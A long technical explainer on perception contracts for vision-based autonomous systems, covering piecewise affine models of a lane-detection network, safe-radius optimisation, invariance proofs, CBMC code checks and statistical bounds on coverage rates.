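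Each region is fitted separately, so neighbouring maps rarely agree at their shared border. Suppose the next strip, from 0.6 to 0.9 m, has the line 0.9 z* + 0.05. At the 0.9 m border, this line predicts 0.86 m, while the line from the example predicts 0.82 m. With 300 images on each side and a scatter of 10 cm, chance alone would typically cause a gap of 1.6 cm, so a gap of 4 cm suggests curvature.

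Jumps do not invalidate the proof, since each state belongs to one region and M only has to give a set for each state. They can, however, mislead a reader into thinking that the network's output changes abruptly at 0.9 m. Forcing neighbouring maps to agree along their borders would remove the jumps, but on a grid of rectangles this is a severe restriction. Two maps that agree along an edge must have the same slope in that direction. Across the grid, the predicted offset must therefore be the sum of a function of d* and a function of ψ*, so the effect of d* can no longer depend on ψ*. The 8×10 grid would have 38 free numbers instead of 480. Cutting each rectangle into two triangles relaxes the restriction and leaves 198, but doubles the number of regions to 160.

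### Learning the regions and the maps together

A fixed grid puts its borders at round numbers, regardless of where the network's behaviour changes. Hsieh and colleagues suggest decision trees as a possible next step. Several machine learning methods choose both the borders and the affine maps from the same data.

A model tree splits the data with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the offset is below 0.7 m, and has a linear model at the end of each branch. The regions are still rectangles, but of different sizes. The classic algorithm, M5 from 1992, makes one cut at a time and never revises it. It also scores each cut as if the regions would hold constants instead of linear models, which works badly for perception. If the percept is an exactly linear function of the truth, cutting the region in half removes three quarters of the variance around a constant, so the cut scores well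 even though it doesn't improve the linear fit.

Wang, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *CLARITree*, judge cuts by how well the linear models fit. Their algorithm tries each possible first cut, completes the tree with a quick greedy rule, keeps the cut that leads to the best complete tree, and then repeats this inside each part. A fixed penalty per region keeps the tree small. In a comparison with six other methods on 16 datasets, with at most 16 regions per tree, the algorithm came first or tied for first on nearly all of them. On a dataset of aircraft-wing noise, it explained 88% of the variance in new data, compared with 54% for M5 and 89% for a method that searches for the optimal tree. On the five largest datasets, the optimal search ran out of time after ten minutes. None of the datasets concerns camera perception, so the ranking might differ for it.

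Roselli and Frank (2025), in *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees*, find all the cuts and models in a single optimisation. Their trees match the accuracy of other methods and are consistently smaller, but the computation is so slow that some results are only the best found within a time limit. They also try slanted cuts, which combine several variables and can make a tree even smaller, though they consider such cuts harder to interpret.

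Bemporad (2021), in *Piecewise linear regression and classification*, uses slanted borders from the start. His algorithm, PARC, works as follows:

1. Group the data points into K clusters by position.
2. Fit an affine map to each cluster by ridge regression.
3. Find straight borders that separate the clusters as well as possible.
4. Move each point to the cluster that suits it best, counting both the error of the cluster's map and the point's position relative to the borders.
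5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no point moves.

The procedure always stops, but the result may be a local optimum that depends on the initial clusters, so it is wise to run it from several starting points. PARC uses a single set of regions for all outputs, which suits a percept with two components. Separate trees for offset and heading would produce two sets of regions that the analyst would have to overlay. Bemporad also mentions that one can drop very small clusters as outliers. This is reasonable for prediction but dangerous here, because a small cluster may contain misreadings that a safety argument has to address.

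PARC's maps can still jump at the borders. Other methods rule this out through the form of the function. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) states the regression problem for a difference of two maxima:

f(x) = max(a₁·x, a₂·x, …) − max(b₁·x, b₂·x, …)

If x includes a constant entry of 1, each term is an affine function. The maximum of several affine functions is continuous but has corners, so the difference of two such maxima is also continuous. The borders between regions lie where the largest term in either maximum changes. *Locally Near Optimal Piecewise Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2026) bounds the average squared error of such a fit. The bound shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of data points and grows with the number of pieces.

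The fixed grid is the simplest to read, since the offset and heading directly determine the cell. With a 16-region tree, the reader answers at most four questions to find the region, and there are far fewer maps to read than in an 80-cell grid. With PARC, the reader must compute a score for each of the K regions and find the highest. A difference of two maxima with five terms each can have up to 25 regions, and the formula does not list them.

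The proof is also easiest with rectangles, because each region is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each state variable. Slanted borders add linear inequalities, which optimisation programs handle well, but checking the C code then involves extra multiplications and rounding. The number of regions matters more if a solver has to search all of them at once. When Bemporad used a solver to find the input that brings a PARC model's output closest to a target, it took 8 milliseconds with 3 regions and 1,420 milliseconds with 30. Hsieh and colleagues avoid this growth by solving a separate small problem for each region.

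Wang and colleagues use yes-or-no variables to make the tree's cuts but leave those variables out of the linear models, and an analyst could treat "dawn" the same way. If the tree then cuts by light, the pooled map was averaging over two different behaviours. In the earlier example with errors of 10 cm in opposite directions, the tree would give two accurate lines. M could then allow, for each state, a small set around either line.

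All these methods choose regions where the maps are accurate, but the proof also requires each region's radius to be safe for every state in it. A tree may cover a large part of the lane with one region because a single line fits the percepts there, and the state that tolerates the least error then limits the radius for the whole region. Near the lane centre, where the car tolerates only small errors, the proof may require small regions even if the network's behaviour is perfectly linear. An analyst who learns the regions from data will probably have to split some of them further once the safe radii are known.

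## Sizing the set around each map and proving the loop safe

After fitting the maps, the next step is to set a radius r_i for each region. Hsieh and colleagues derive it from the safety requirement, so their sets are safe but may leave out some of the network's outputs. Li and colleagues calculate it from the residuals, so their sets may be unsafe.

### The largest safe radius

The strip from the previous section, with true offsets from 0.9 to 1.2 m and the fitted line 0.8 d* + 0.1, is enough to show how a safety requirement fixes a radius. The example still needs a rule for how the car moves. Suppose that in each step the controller corrects a fifth of the perceived offset z:

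d*′ = d* − 0.2 z

Suppose also that the car has to stay within 1.2 m of the lane centre, so the requirement is |d*| ≤ 1.2.

A percept is unsafe if it takes the next offset past 1.2 m. On the car's own side of the lane this happens when d* − 0.2 z > 1.2, which means z < 5 d* − 6. For a car at exactly 1.2 m, every negative percept is unsafe, because it puts the car on the wrong side of the centre and the controller then steers outwards. The line predicts 1.06 m there, so the nearest unsafe percept is 1.06 m away. For other offsets in the strip the distance is

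(0.8 d* + 0.1) − (5 d* − 6) = 6.1 − 4.2 d*

which falls from 2.32 m at the inner edge to 1.06 m at the outer edge. Percepts that would throw the car across the lane and out on the far side are at least 9.68 m from the prediction and play no part. The whole strip shares one radius, so the radius has to be just under 1.06 m.

For the real car, Hsieh and colleagues use two short algorithms. ComputeAAP (AAP stands for "approximate abstraction of perception") runs once per region. It fits A_i and b_i by linear regression and then calls MinDist, which passes this problem to a solver:

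minimise ‖z − (A_i m*(x) + b_i)‖ over x, z and x′

subject to x ∈ X_i, x′ = f(x, g(z)), x′ ∉ I

The solver searches the region's states and all percepts together for the percept that comes closest to the map's prediction while still taking the car out of I. The dynamics f are the three equations of the bicycle model. The steering rule g has three branches (full lock left, full lock right and everything between), and each becomes an equation that links the percept to the steering angle. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 7 to 10 seconds per region on average.

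Because of the sines and the arctangent, the problem can have several local minima. A method that stopped at the wrong one would overestimate the distance, and the resulting set could contain an unsafe percept. MinDist therefore needs a solver that also reports how far its answer r̂ may lie above the true minimum r*. If this bound is bnd, then r* is greater than r̂ − bnd, and MinDist sets

r_i = r̂ − bnd

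In the example, a solver might return 1.07 m with a bound of 0.02 m, which gives a radius of 1.05 m. A looser bound would only make the set smaller than necessary. The bound accounts for error in the solver's search, but not for error from approximating the sines and arctangents when entering the problem.

Sometimes the solver proves the problem infeasible, meaning that no percept can take the car out of I from anywhere in the region. MinDist then sets the radius to infinity, so M(x) contains every conceivable percept. The published pseudocode does this in an "else" branch, for any result other than an optimal or suboptimal one. An implementation should check that the solver has proved infeasibility, because the same branch would also assign an infinite radius after a timeout, even if a tiny perception error in that region could take the car out of I.

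If the prediction itself is unsafe for some state in the region, the smallest distance is zero and r̂ − bnd is negative. M(x) is then empty throughout the region, because no percept can lie within a negative distance of the prediction. Rounding this value up to zero would be a mistake, because M(x) would then contain the unsafe prediction.

### Why the sets vanish near the lane centre

In their main experiments, Hsieh and colleagues require more than staying in the lane. The tracking error V, the length of the vector (d*, ψ*), must never grow from one step to the next. In MinDist, the condition x′ ∉ I becomes V(m*(x′)) > V(m*(x)). Hsieh explains in his dissertation that this avoids having to pick an invariant in advance, because if the error never grows, every set of the form "tracking error at most c" is an invariant.

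Near the lane centre, a biased network cannot meet this requirement. Suppose the line 0.8 d* + 0.1 also holds in the strip from 0 to 0.3 m. For a centred car, it predicts a percept of 0.1 m, and the controller moves the car 2 cm to the left, increasing the error from zero to 2 cm. The only acceptable percept at that state is exactly zero. Because the prediction is not zero, the set is empty for the entire strip.

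The controller stops correcting where the predicted percept is zero, and solving 0.8 d* + 0.1 = 0 gives d* = −0.125. The network's bias therefore draws the car towards a line 12.5 cm left of the centre, and a car that starts between the centre and that line moves further from the centre with each step. The prediction is unsafe for offsets from −12.5 cm to about +1.1 cm. A finer grid could confine the empty sets to this band but not remove them.

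Hsieh and colleagues compare the loop with M to a controller whose measurements have a fixed resolution, which cannot bring a system exactly to its target. They add that the missing proof matters little, because a centred and aligned car is safe. Such a car is safe, but the argument is incomplete, because the loop with M has no next step where M(x) is empty. This matters at the centre, where a good lane keeper spends its time.

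A less strict requirement restores the sets. The table gives the upper limit on the radius for three requirements, assuming the same line holds across the lane.

| Requirement for the next step | −0.3 to 0 m | 0 to 0.3 m | 0.9 to 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car gets no further from the centre | No valid set | No valid set | 0.82 m |
| The same, except that it may move freely within 20 cm of the centre | 0.06 m | 0.26 m | 0.82 m |
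| The car stays within 1.2 m of the centre | 4.64 m | 4.84 m | 1.06 m |

The exception in the middle row works only if the free zone includes the point where the car comes to rest. With a zone of 10 cm, the strip on the left would still have no valid set. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes such a zone. It requires an error function to shrink everywhere outside a target set and places no condition on the function inside it. For their landing aircraft, the target set limits the position to within 3.6 m of the planned path.

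The last row has the opposite weakness. Its radius of 4.84 m exceeds the width of the lane, so it hardly limits the network. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, describe the same pattern, in which a requirement to stay in the lane allows large errors in the middle but only small ones at the edge.

The pattern is even more extreme for the full car model. Hsieh and colleagues also tried requiring the tracking error to stay at or below 1.27, the limit of their hand-derived invariant. In the worst case, a car 0.9 m off centre and pointing 15° outwards steers outwards at full lock. After one step it is 1.11 m off centre with a heading of 20° and a tracking error of 1.17, which is still within the limit. Solved region by region, the problem is therefore infeasible in six of the grid's eight strips, and the radius there is infinite. Coverage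 in those strips is certain whatever the network does, so the proof depends entirely on the two outermost strips.

### Proving that M preserves the invariant

Later work calls a set-valued model like M a perception contract if it covers the network's percepts and preserves the invariant. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) requires both for every state in the invariant. Only testing can support the claim that M covers the percepts, but M preserves the invariant because of how MinDist sets the radius.

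The claim is that if the regions cover I and every radius comes from MinDist, then f(x, g(z)) lies in I for every x in I and every z in M(x). The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any state x in I. Since the regions cover I, x lies in some region X_i.
2. Take any percept z in M(x). Its distance from the prediction is at most r_i, which is less than r*, the smallest distance in the region between a prediction and a percept that is unsafe at the same state.
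3. Suppose f(x, g(z)) were outside I. Then x and z would satisfy all the constraints in MinDist, and their distance would be at least r*. This contradicts step 2, so f(x, g(z)) lies in I.
4. If the radius is infinite, the solver has proved that no such pair exists, so f(x, g(z)) lies in I for every percept.

By induction, a run of the loop with M that starts in I stays in I. If M(x) is empty, the claim holds trivially because there is no z to check, so the empty sets near the lane centre do not show up in the proof.

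Hsieh and colleagues reach the same conclusion through their Proposition 2, but the printed version is stronger than what the optimisation guarantees. It states that M(x) contains no percept that would be unsafe at any state in the region, whereas MinDist compares each prediction only with percepts that are unsafe at the same state. In the strip from 0.9 to 1.2 m, the set for a car at 0.9 m runs from about −0.24 to 1.88 m. It contains the percept −0.1 m, which would be unsafe for a car at 1.2 m, so the printed proposition is false here. This percept is harmless for the car at 0.9 m because it leads to an offset of 0.92 m. The proof needs only the weaker statement, which Hsieh uses in his dissertation. Enforcing the stronger one would also reduce precision, because it would cut the radius from 1.06 to 0.82 m.

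A more serious problem is the assumption in step 1. The one-dimensional example meets it, since eight strips of 0.3 m cover every offset up to 1.2 m. The real car's grid ends at 1.2 m and 15°, and the car can leave it without breaking the requirement on the tracking error. Suppose the car is 1 m right of centre and points 15° inwards, and the network's heading estimate is off by 7°, so the car steers slightly further inwards. After one step it is 0.92 m off centre and its tracking error has fallen from 1.03 to 0.96, as required. But its heading is now 15.2°, which belongs to no region, so M is undefined there and the induction cannot continue.

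Extending the grid to the whole set of states with a tracking error of at most 1.27 would also show that this set is not quite invariant under the study's own equations, even with perfect perception. A car that is 0.8 m off centre and points 56.5° outwards has a tracking error of 1.2698. Even steering inwards at full lock, it ends the step 0.90 m off centre at 51.2°, with a tracking error of 1.2709. No percept could keep this car in the set, because its wheels are already at full lock. This does not show up in the derivation by hand, because that treats the motion as continuous and covers only steering angles below the cut-off. Hsieh's dissertation poses the optimisation over the whole set at once, with one map and one radius, so this state would make an exact solver return a distance of zero and an empty set for every state.

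The leak is tiny, and a limit of 1.25 closes it while still admitting all the starting states. It is simpler to use the grid itself as the invariant, since the regions cover it by definition. With perfect perception the car stays inside the grid, so it can tolerate some error everywhere. It can tolerate the least at two opposite corners. At one of them, the car is 1.2 m to the left and points 15° to the right, back towards the centre. To keep its heading within 15°, it must not steer any further to the right. With a correct percept it steers 4.1° to the left, so a heading error of slightly more than 4° would take it out of the grid.

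With a perfect map, the radius in that corner is about 0.07. Since the percept mixes metres and radians, this allows an error of either 7 cm in offset or 4° in heading. A circle suits the steering rule poorly because a 7 cm offset error changes the rule's output by only 0.6°. An ellipse that allows up to 30 cm of offset error or 2.9° of heading error would be just as safe and probably contain many more of the network's outputs. Hsieh and colleagues note that their method also works with other distance measures, including rescaled ones.

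### Checking the code that runs in the car

The optimisation and the proof deal with formulas, but a car runs a program. Hsieh and colleagues therefore check the result again with CBMC, which translates a C program into a logical formula and searches for inputs that violate an assertion. M becomes a contract in the programmer's sense: a precondition on the input of a function and a postcondition on its output. For the strip in the example, the contract and the check of one step could look like this:

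```c
double M(double d)                    // d is the true offset
  __CPROVER_requires(0.9 <= d && d <= 1.2)
  __CPROVER_ensures(
    fabs(__CPROVER_return_value - (0.8*d + 0.1)) <= 1.05);

void one_step(void) {
  double d;                           // any value
  __CPROVER_assume(0.9 <= d && d <= 1.2);
  double next = d - 0.2 * M(d);
  __CPROVER_assert(-1.2 <= next && next <= 1.2,
                   "stays within 1.2 m");
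}
```

The function M has no body. When CBMC reaches the call, it checks the precondition and then lets the function return any number that satisfies the postcondition. If the assertion holds for all of these numbers and all starting values of d, the step is safe. The full model has the same form. Its precondition requires the state to lie in one of the N regions, and its postcondition requires the percept for a state in X_i to be within r_i of that region's prediction. One step contains no loop, so CBMC can examine it completely, and the induction extends the result to drives of any length.

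This check repeats the optimisation's work by a different method, so it can catch a mistake in the radii or in the equations given to the solver. It also covers differences between the formulas and the code. The steering rule contains arctan(K · d / v), which fails if the speed v is zero. Programmers usually avoid the division by using the library function atan2(K*d, v). The two agree for any positive speed, but atan2 gives a different angle if the car reverses. Hsieh and colleagues use this example in their 2021 preprint to argue that a proof about formulas may not hold for the program. Rounding is another difference, though the tool's treatment of library functions such as sine limits how exact the check can be.

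CBMC may not detect the gaps described above. If the set for a region is empty, no return value satisfies the postcondition, so CBMC has nothing to check and every assertion passes. A developer can catch this by adding an obviously false assertion after the call to M. If CBMC reports no violation, the set is empty. To ensure that the car never leaves the regions, the final assertion should require the new state to meet M's precondition. An assertion that only compares the tracking errors before and after the step would pass for the car with the 15.2° heading.

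This program does not include the network. A successful check proves that the controller is safe for every percept that M allows, provided the vehicle moves exactly as the bicycle model predicts.

### Taking the radius from the data

In the strip from 0.9 to 1.2 m, the four residuals are all 2 cm, and the largest safe radius is almost 106 cm. Any radius between these limits gives a set that is safe and contains all four percepts. If the residuals in some region were larger than the largest safe radius, no radius would achieve both, and the developer would have to improve the network, narrow the operating domain, use smaller regions or relax the requirement. A developer who sets the radius from the data and then tests safety can see this conflict directly.

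Li and colleagues apply quantile regression to the distances between the percepts and the fitted centre of the set. Let s_k be this distance for the k-th sample and r(x) the radius, which may vary with the state. Quantile regression chooses the function r that minimises

(1 − p) · Σ (r(x_k) − s_k) + p · Σ (s_k − r(x_k))

where the first sum runs over the samples inside the set and the second over those outside. The number p is the share of samples that should end up inside.

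Suppose ten percepts lie 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 30 cm from the centre, and p is 85%. At a radius of 10 cm, eight are inside and two outside. One more centimetre adds 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 to the first sum and takes 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 off the second, so a larger radius is better. At 20 cm, nine are inside and one outside. One more centimetre adds 1.35 to the first sum and takes only 0.85 off the second, so a smaller radius is better. The minimum is at 12 cm, where the set contains nine of the ten percepts. The radius would still be 12 cm if the 30 cm misreading were 3 m. This is sensible for describing typical behaviour, but the set leaves out the output most likely to cause an accident.

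For the landing aircraft, Li and colleagues want at least 90% of all percepts to fall inside the set, so they set p to 91% to allow for sampling error. Some later methods instead set the radius by conformal prediction, a statistical technique with a guarantee about new samples.

This calculation doesn't involve safety, which needs a separate proof. Li and colleagues use reachability analysis, which computes every state the loop with M can reach at each point in time. In the example, with a radius of 2 cm and the same line throughout, a car that starts between 0.9 and 1.2 m lies between 0.732 and 0.992 m after one step and between 0.591 and 0.817 m after two. The loop is safe if all these intervals meet the requirement. An invariant proves safety for unlimited time, but reachability analysis suits a landing better because a landing ends at the runway and its requirement changes on the way,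 as the aircraft has to stay within a sequence of shrinking boxes.

The algorithm DaRePC (short for "data and requirement guided perception contracts") combines the two parts. It starts with a set of initial states, a range of environments and one nominal environment in which at least one landing is known to succeed, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fit M to samples from all the environments, and put the set of initial states in a queue.
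2. Take a set from the queue and compute the states that the loop with M can reach from it.
3. If they all meet the requirement at all times, this set is done. Go on with the next one.
4. If at some time all of them violate the requirement, stop and report the set and the current environments as a counterexample.
5. If only some of them violate it, split the set in two and put both halves back in the queue. Shrink the range of environments towards the nominal one, fit M again and return to step 2.
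6. When the queue is empty, return M and the remaining environments.

Steps 4 and 5 treat violations differently because the computed states include some that the real aircraft cannot reach. If only a few computed states lie outside the permitted box, the real aircraft may never reach them. Smaller initial sets and narrower environments make the computation more precise and may remove the violation. If all the computed states lie outside the box, the real aircraft must be outside too, provided that M covers its percepts.

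Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes with a contract or a counterexample if four assumptions hold. M must cover the percepts and must approach the network's actual output as the environments shrink towards the nominal one. The reachability analysis must become exact in the limit, and the system must not sit exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The coverage assumption is the hardest to accept, because the algorithm is designed for only 90% coverage. The environments may also shrink without limit, so a successful run can end with an operating domain too narrow to be useful.

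As printed, the algorithm fits M again in step 5 but does not recheck the initial sets that passed with the earlier M. Those results still hold if each new M(x) lies inside the old one, and Li and colleagues observed this nesting in a test. But regression does not guarantee it, since dropping samples can shift the centre of a set. Repeating the reachability analysis for all the initial states with the final M would show whether they still pass.

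The 2025 method of Li and colleagues largely avoids this problem. It keeps the quantile regression but tests an entire region of interest after every fit. The user chooses this region in advance, because the requirement is hard to prove for the whole state space. The method divides the region into small cells and uses CROWN, a tool for bounding the outputs of neural networks, to compute an upper limit on the growth of the error function in each cell. If the function might not shrink somewhere in the region outside the target set, the algorithm narrows the environments and fits M again. It has no initial sets to split, and it always tests the last M it fits.

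Astorga and colleagues look for a set that meets both demands from the start. A learning program builds a contract, a decision tree that accepts every pair of true and perceived values in the sample. A verification program then searches for a percept that the contract accepts but that would take the system out of its invariant. If it finds one, the learner builds a new contract that excludes it. The sets can take any shape that a tree can describe, so they can follow the border of the safe percepts more closely than a circle can. The search can succeed only if every percept in the sample preserves the invariant, which restricts the method to parts of the state space where the network already works well enough.

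## Testing how often the network's output falls inside the set

The safety proof covers only the percepts in M(x), so the last step of the procedure tests how often the network's output is in that set.

### The coverage rate and its estimate

The coverage rate p of a region is the probability that a percept lies in M(x) when the tester draws the state and the environment at random. It depends on how the tester draws them. Hsieh and colleagues sample both uniformly. Nobody can compute p exactly, because that would take every possible image, but the share of hits in a sample of N new pairs estimates it:

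p̂ = (number of pairs with ‖z − (A_i z* + b_i)‖ ≤ r_i) / N

In the earlier example, the strip from 0.9 to 1.2 m has the line 0.8 d* + 0.1 and a radius of 1.05 m. For a car at 1 m, the prediction is 0.9 m, so a percept of 0.7 m is only 0.2 m away and counts as a hit. If the network picks the wrong lane for a car at 1.2 m and outputs −2.8 m, the percept is 3.86 m from the prediction and counts as a miss.

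The rate is an average over the region, so 96% may mean that one image in 25 fails wherever the car is, or that the network always fails in one small corner of the region and never elsewhere. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the rate as the probability that the car is safe, since real driving has a different mix of states and environments.

### A lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality

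In 2021 the group reported only the share of hits. The 2022 paper adds a lower bound on p, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations between 0 and 1. With 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, p̂ is such an average, and for any margin t

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2Nt²)

The right-hand side limits how often luck alone makes the sample look better than the network by t or more. The tester chooses an acceptable risk δ of this happening, sets exp(−2Nt²) = δ and solves for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

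p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

For 300 images and 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), the margin is √(2.303/600) = 0.062. If 288 of the 300 percepts are hits, p̂ is 0.96 and the bound is 0.898.

Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible p, including p = 0.5, where the share of hits varies most between samples. In samples of 300 images, that share typically varies by 2.9 percentage points at p = 0.5 but by only 0.6 points at p = 0.99, where the margin of 6.2 points is far wider than necessary.

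An exact bound avoids this waste by using the binomial distribution directly. If m of the N percepts are misses, the bound is the value of p at which a result this good or better has probability δ:

Σ (N choose j) (1 − p)ʲ pᴺ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, …, m

With no misses, only the term pᴺ remains, so p = δ^(1/N). For 300 hits out of 300 this gives 0.992, compared with 0.938 from Hoeffding's inequality. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends the exact calculation over both Hoeffding's bound and the common method of subtracting two standard errors. In this example the estimated standard error is zero, so the common method would give a lower bound of 1, wrongly implying that the network never misses. The exact bound is not perfectly tight, because hits come in whole numbers, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing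 language models, describes it as often conservative. It is still the better choice here, and a computer can calculate it instantly.

### Many regions at once

Each bound holds with 90% confidence, so up to 16 of the 160 bounds for the car's finest grid could be wrong on average. For all 160 to hold together with 90% confidence, the tester can use δ = 0.1/160 for each region. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most 160 × 0.1/160 = 0.1, and the Hoeffding margin grows to √(ln(1600)/600) = 0.111.

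| Hits out of 300 | Hoeffding, one region | Exact, one region | Hoeffding, all 160 | Exact, all 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.889 | 0.976 |
| 297 | 0.928 | 0.978 | 0.879 | 0.955 |
| 288 | 0.898 | 0.941 | 0.849 | 0.910 |
| 240 | 0.738 | 0.767 | 0.689 | 0.717 |

Hsieh and colleagues give a margin of 0.062, which is correct for any single region that someone picks before seeing the results. It doesn't hold for the whole map at once, or for regions picked because their results look best. To keep the Hoeffding margin at 0.062 for all 160 regions together, they would need about 960 images per region, or 154,000 in total instead of 48,000.

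Pooling all 48,000 images estimates the rate for the whole grid with a margin of 0.005. But that rate could be as high as 95% even if no image from eight of the regions produced an output inside the set, and the car might spend its time in those regions.

Peper, Miao and colleagues face the same difficulty in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), where a simulated car has to climb out of a valley. They divide the car's position and speed into 1,073 cells and the perception error into 11 intervals, then compute an exact confidence interval for how often each error occurs in each cell. Their printed algorithm splits the risk among the 11 error intervals but not among the cells. The stated confidence therefore applies to one cell at a time, but their theorem needs it to apply to the whole model.

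Peper and colleagues later check the model against data from a new environment. They report the median confidence across cells instead of the lowest, because cells with few data points there get very low confidence. The median is more stable, but almost half of the cells can have lower confidence. For a safety argument, it seems wiser to collect more images in the sparse cells.

### Planning the size of a test

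Solving the Hoeffding bound for N shows how many images a given margin requires:

N = ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

A margin of 1% at 99.9% confidence requires 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500 images. Halving the margin quadruples this number, while going from 99% to 99.9% confidence raises it only by half. Li and colleagues chose these values for their landing aircraft and rounded the number up to 40,000. Their model has a single set-valued function for the whole landing approach, but using the same margin and confidence in each of the car's 160 regions would take 5.5 million images.

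Showing only that p exceeds some target often takes far fewer images. With the exact bound, showing that p exceeds 99% at 99.9% confidence takes 688 images, if all of them are hits.

The probability of passing a test depends on how far the true rate is above the target. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems that answer only some of the questions they get, uses the exact bound to compute this probability for an assumed true rate before anyone collects the data. If the target is 95% at 90% confidence and the test has 300 images, the network may miss at most nine times. A network with a true rate of 98% then has a 92% chance of passing, but one with a true rate of 96%, which also meets the target, has only a 24% chance. Raising that to 90% would take roughly 2,800 images. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the coverage rate is below the target.

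### Why the fitting data cannot serve as the test

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if M is fixed before the tester draws the images. Each image is then an independent trial with the same probability p of a hit. If the developer has adjusted M to the images, p̂ partly measures how well M was fitted to them. With only two images, for example, a regression line passes exactly through both percepts, so both are hits even with a radius of zero, but the next percept will almost certainly miss. Langford describes a valid test as a game in which the learner must commit to a model before the verifier draws the examples.

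Hsieh and colleagues follow this rule by testing on separate images, but Li and colleagues break it by using the same sample to fit the sets and to derive the bound. Their algorithm computes the sample size from the formula above, draws the sample, and fits both the centre and the radius of the sets to it. Since 91% of that sample should lie inside the sets and the margin is 1%, they conclude that at least 90% of all percepts do. The proof in their appendix applies Hoeffding's inequality as if M had been fixed in advance. Quantile regression puts roughly the chosen share of the sample inside the sets however poor the network is, so a score of about 91% on that sample does not test the network.

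The numerical error is probably small in their case. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out how far quantile regression falls short on new data. For a linear model with d adjustable numbers, n samples and a target share α above one half, the share on new data is approximately

α − (α − ½) · d/n

With a target of 90% and ten samples per adjustable number, this comes to 86%. The result assumes a correct linear model and a large d, so it is only a rough guide elsewhere. If the aircraft's radius function had 50 adjustable numbers, the shortfall with 40,000 samples would be 0.05 percentage points. With seven adjustable numbers fitted to 300 images, as in one region of the car's grid, the shortfall would be about one percentage point. Bai and colleagues found severe shortfalls when they used neural networks instead of linear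 models.

The refinement step reuses the data a second time. It removes the worst lighting conditions, and Li and colleagues then apply the bound to the remaining samples. Some conditions will have survived because the network happened to do well on the few samples from them.

Drawing a new sample from the final range of environments would solve both problems, but would require simulating about 34,500 more images. Li and colleagues report that 92.4% of percepts lie inside their final sets. If 40,000 new samples gave the same share, the coverage rate would be at least 91.5% with 99.9% confidence. This bound would be valid, though the estimate would probably hardly change.

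In new data from 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 percepts fell inside the set. These percepts come from a different distribution, because a landing aircraft stays close to its planned path. They are also not independent, since consecutive images in a landing share the same light and nearly the same view. Treating all 30,000 as independent would give a lower bound of 98.0% at 90% confidence. It is safer to treat each landing's share of hits as one observation, which also lies between 0 and 1. If the 30 landings are equally long, the margin is then 0.196 and the lower bound drops to 79%. Langford calls independence the only assumption behind his bounds that nobody can verify. Recorded drives clearly violate it, so a tester should count each drive, rather than each frame, as one observation.

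Using the test set to choose between models is a milder form of reuse. If a developer tests three versions of M for a region and reports the best, dividing δ by three restores the guarantee but raises the margin for 300 images from 0.062 to 0.075. This correction is valid only if all three versions existed before the test.

### Reading a low score

A low score can mean that the network is poor or that the set is too small for even a good network. These problems need opposite repairs, and the score alone can't distinguish them. The table shows an invented example with the one-dimensional car from the previous section. The first requirement has the free zone of 20 cm around the centre, and the looser one is only that the car stays within 1.2 m. The residuals follow a bell curve.

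| | Strip from −0.3 to 0 m | Strip from 0.9 to 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Safe radius | 0.06 m | 0.82 m |
| Standard deviation of the residuals | 0.10 m | 1.37 m |
| Share of hits | 45% | 45% |
| Radius that would contain 90% of percepts | 0.16 m | 2.25 m |
| Safe radius under the looser requirement | 4.64 m | 1.06 m |
| Share of hits under the looser requirement | Almost 100% | 56% |

To separate the two cases, the tester sorts the residuals of the existing test images and finds the radius that would contain, say, 90% of them. In the first strip, this radius is 16 cm, which is respectable for a lane detector, so the low score is due to the requirement. In the second strip, it is 2.25 m, more than half the width of the lane. No sensible requirement allows that, so the developer has to improve the network or exclude the conditions in which it fails. If a percept mixes metres and radians, it helps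 to examine each component separately.

A second check is to recompute the radius for a looser requirement. When Hsieh and colleagues did this, the low scores around the lane centre disappeared, but those in two opposite corners of the grid remained. The corner scores may still be due to a small radius rather than large network errors, because a car at the edge of the lane and heading outward has little room for error under any requirement. Telling which is the cause requires examining the residuals.

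Large residuals can have causes other than random scatter. Suppose 240 of 300 percepts fall inside the set, and 50 of the 60 misses come from the 50 images of two-lane roads at dawn. The hit rate is then 0% in that environment and 96% in the others, so one affine map can't fit both. The residuals may also be large because the network's output curves within the region, in which case a finer grid will help.

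A score of exactly zero usually means that M(x) is empty, which the tester can recognise from the negative radius. When the radius is infinite, the score is always 100% and gives no information about the network.

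## Results on cars, farm robots and aircraft

Only two case studies, the lane-keeping car and a farm robot, use affine maps fitted region by region. Both come from the 2022 paper by Hsieh and colleagues. Later work from the same group replaces the maps with decision trees, smooth functions or a logarithmic grid. Nearly all the results come from simulators.

### Lane keeping with LaneNet

For the car, Hsieh and colleagues scored the model on each of the three grids with two sets of test images. One set had the same mix of roads and lighting as the fitting images, and the other had only two-lane roads. The table gives the total time to compute each model.

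| Environments | 8×5 | 8×10 | 8×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three road types | 271 s | 617 s | 1,097 s |
| Two-lane road only | 364 s | 765 s | 1,351 s |

The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions, and even the slowest computation took less than 23 minutes.

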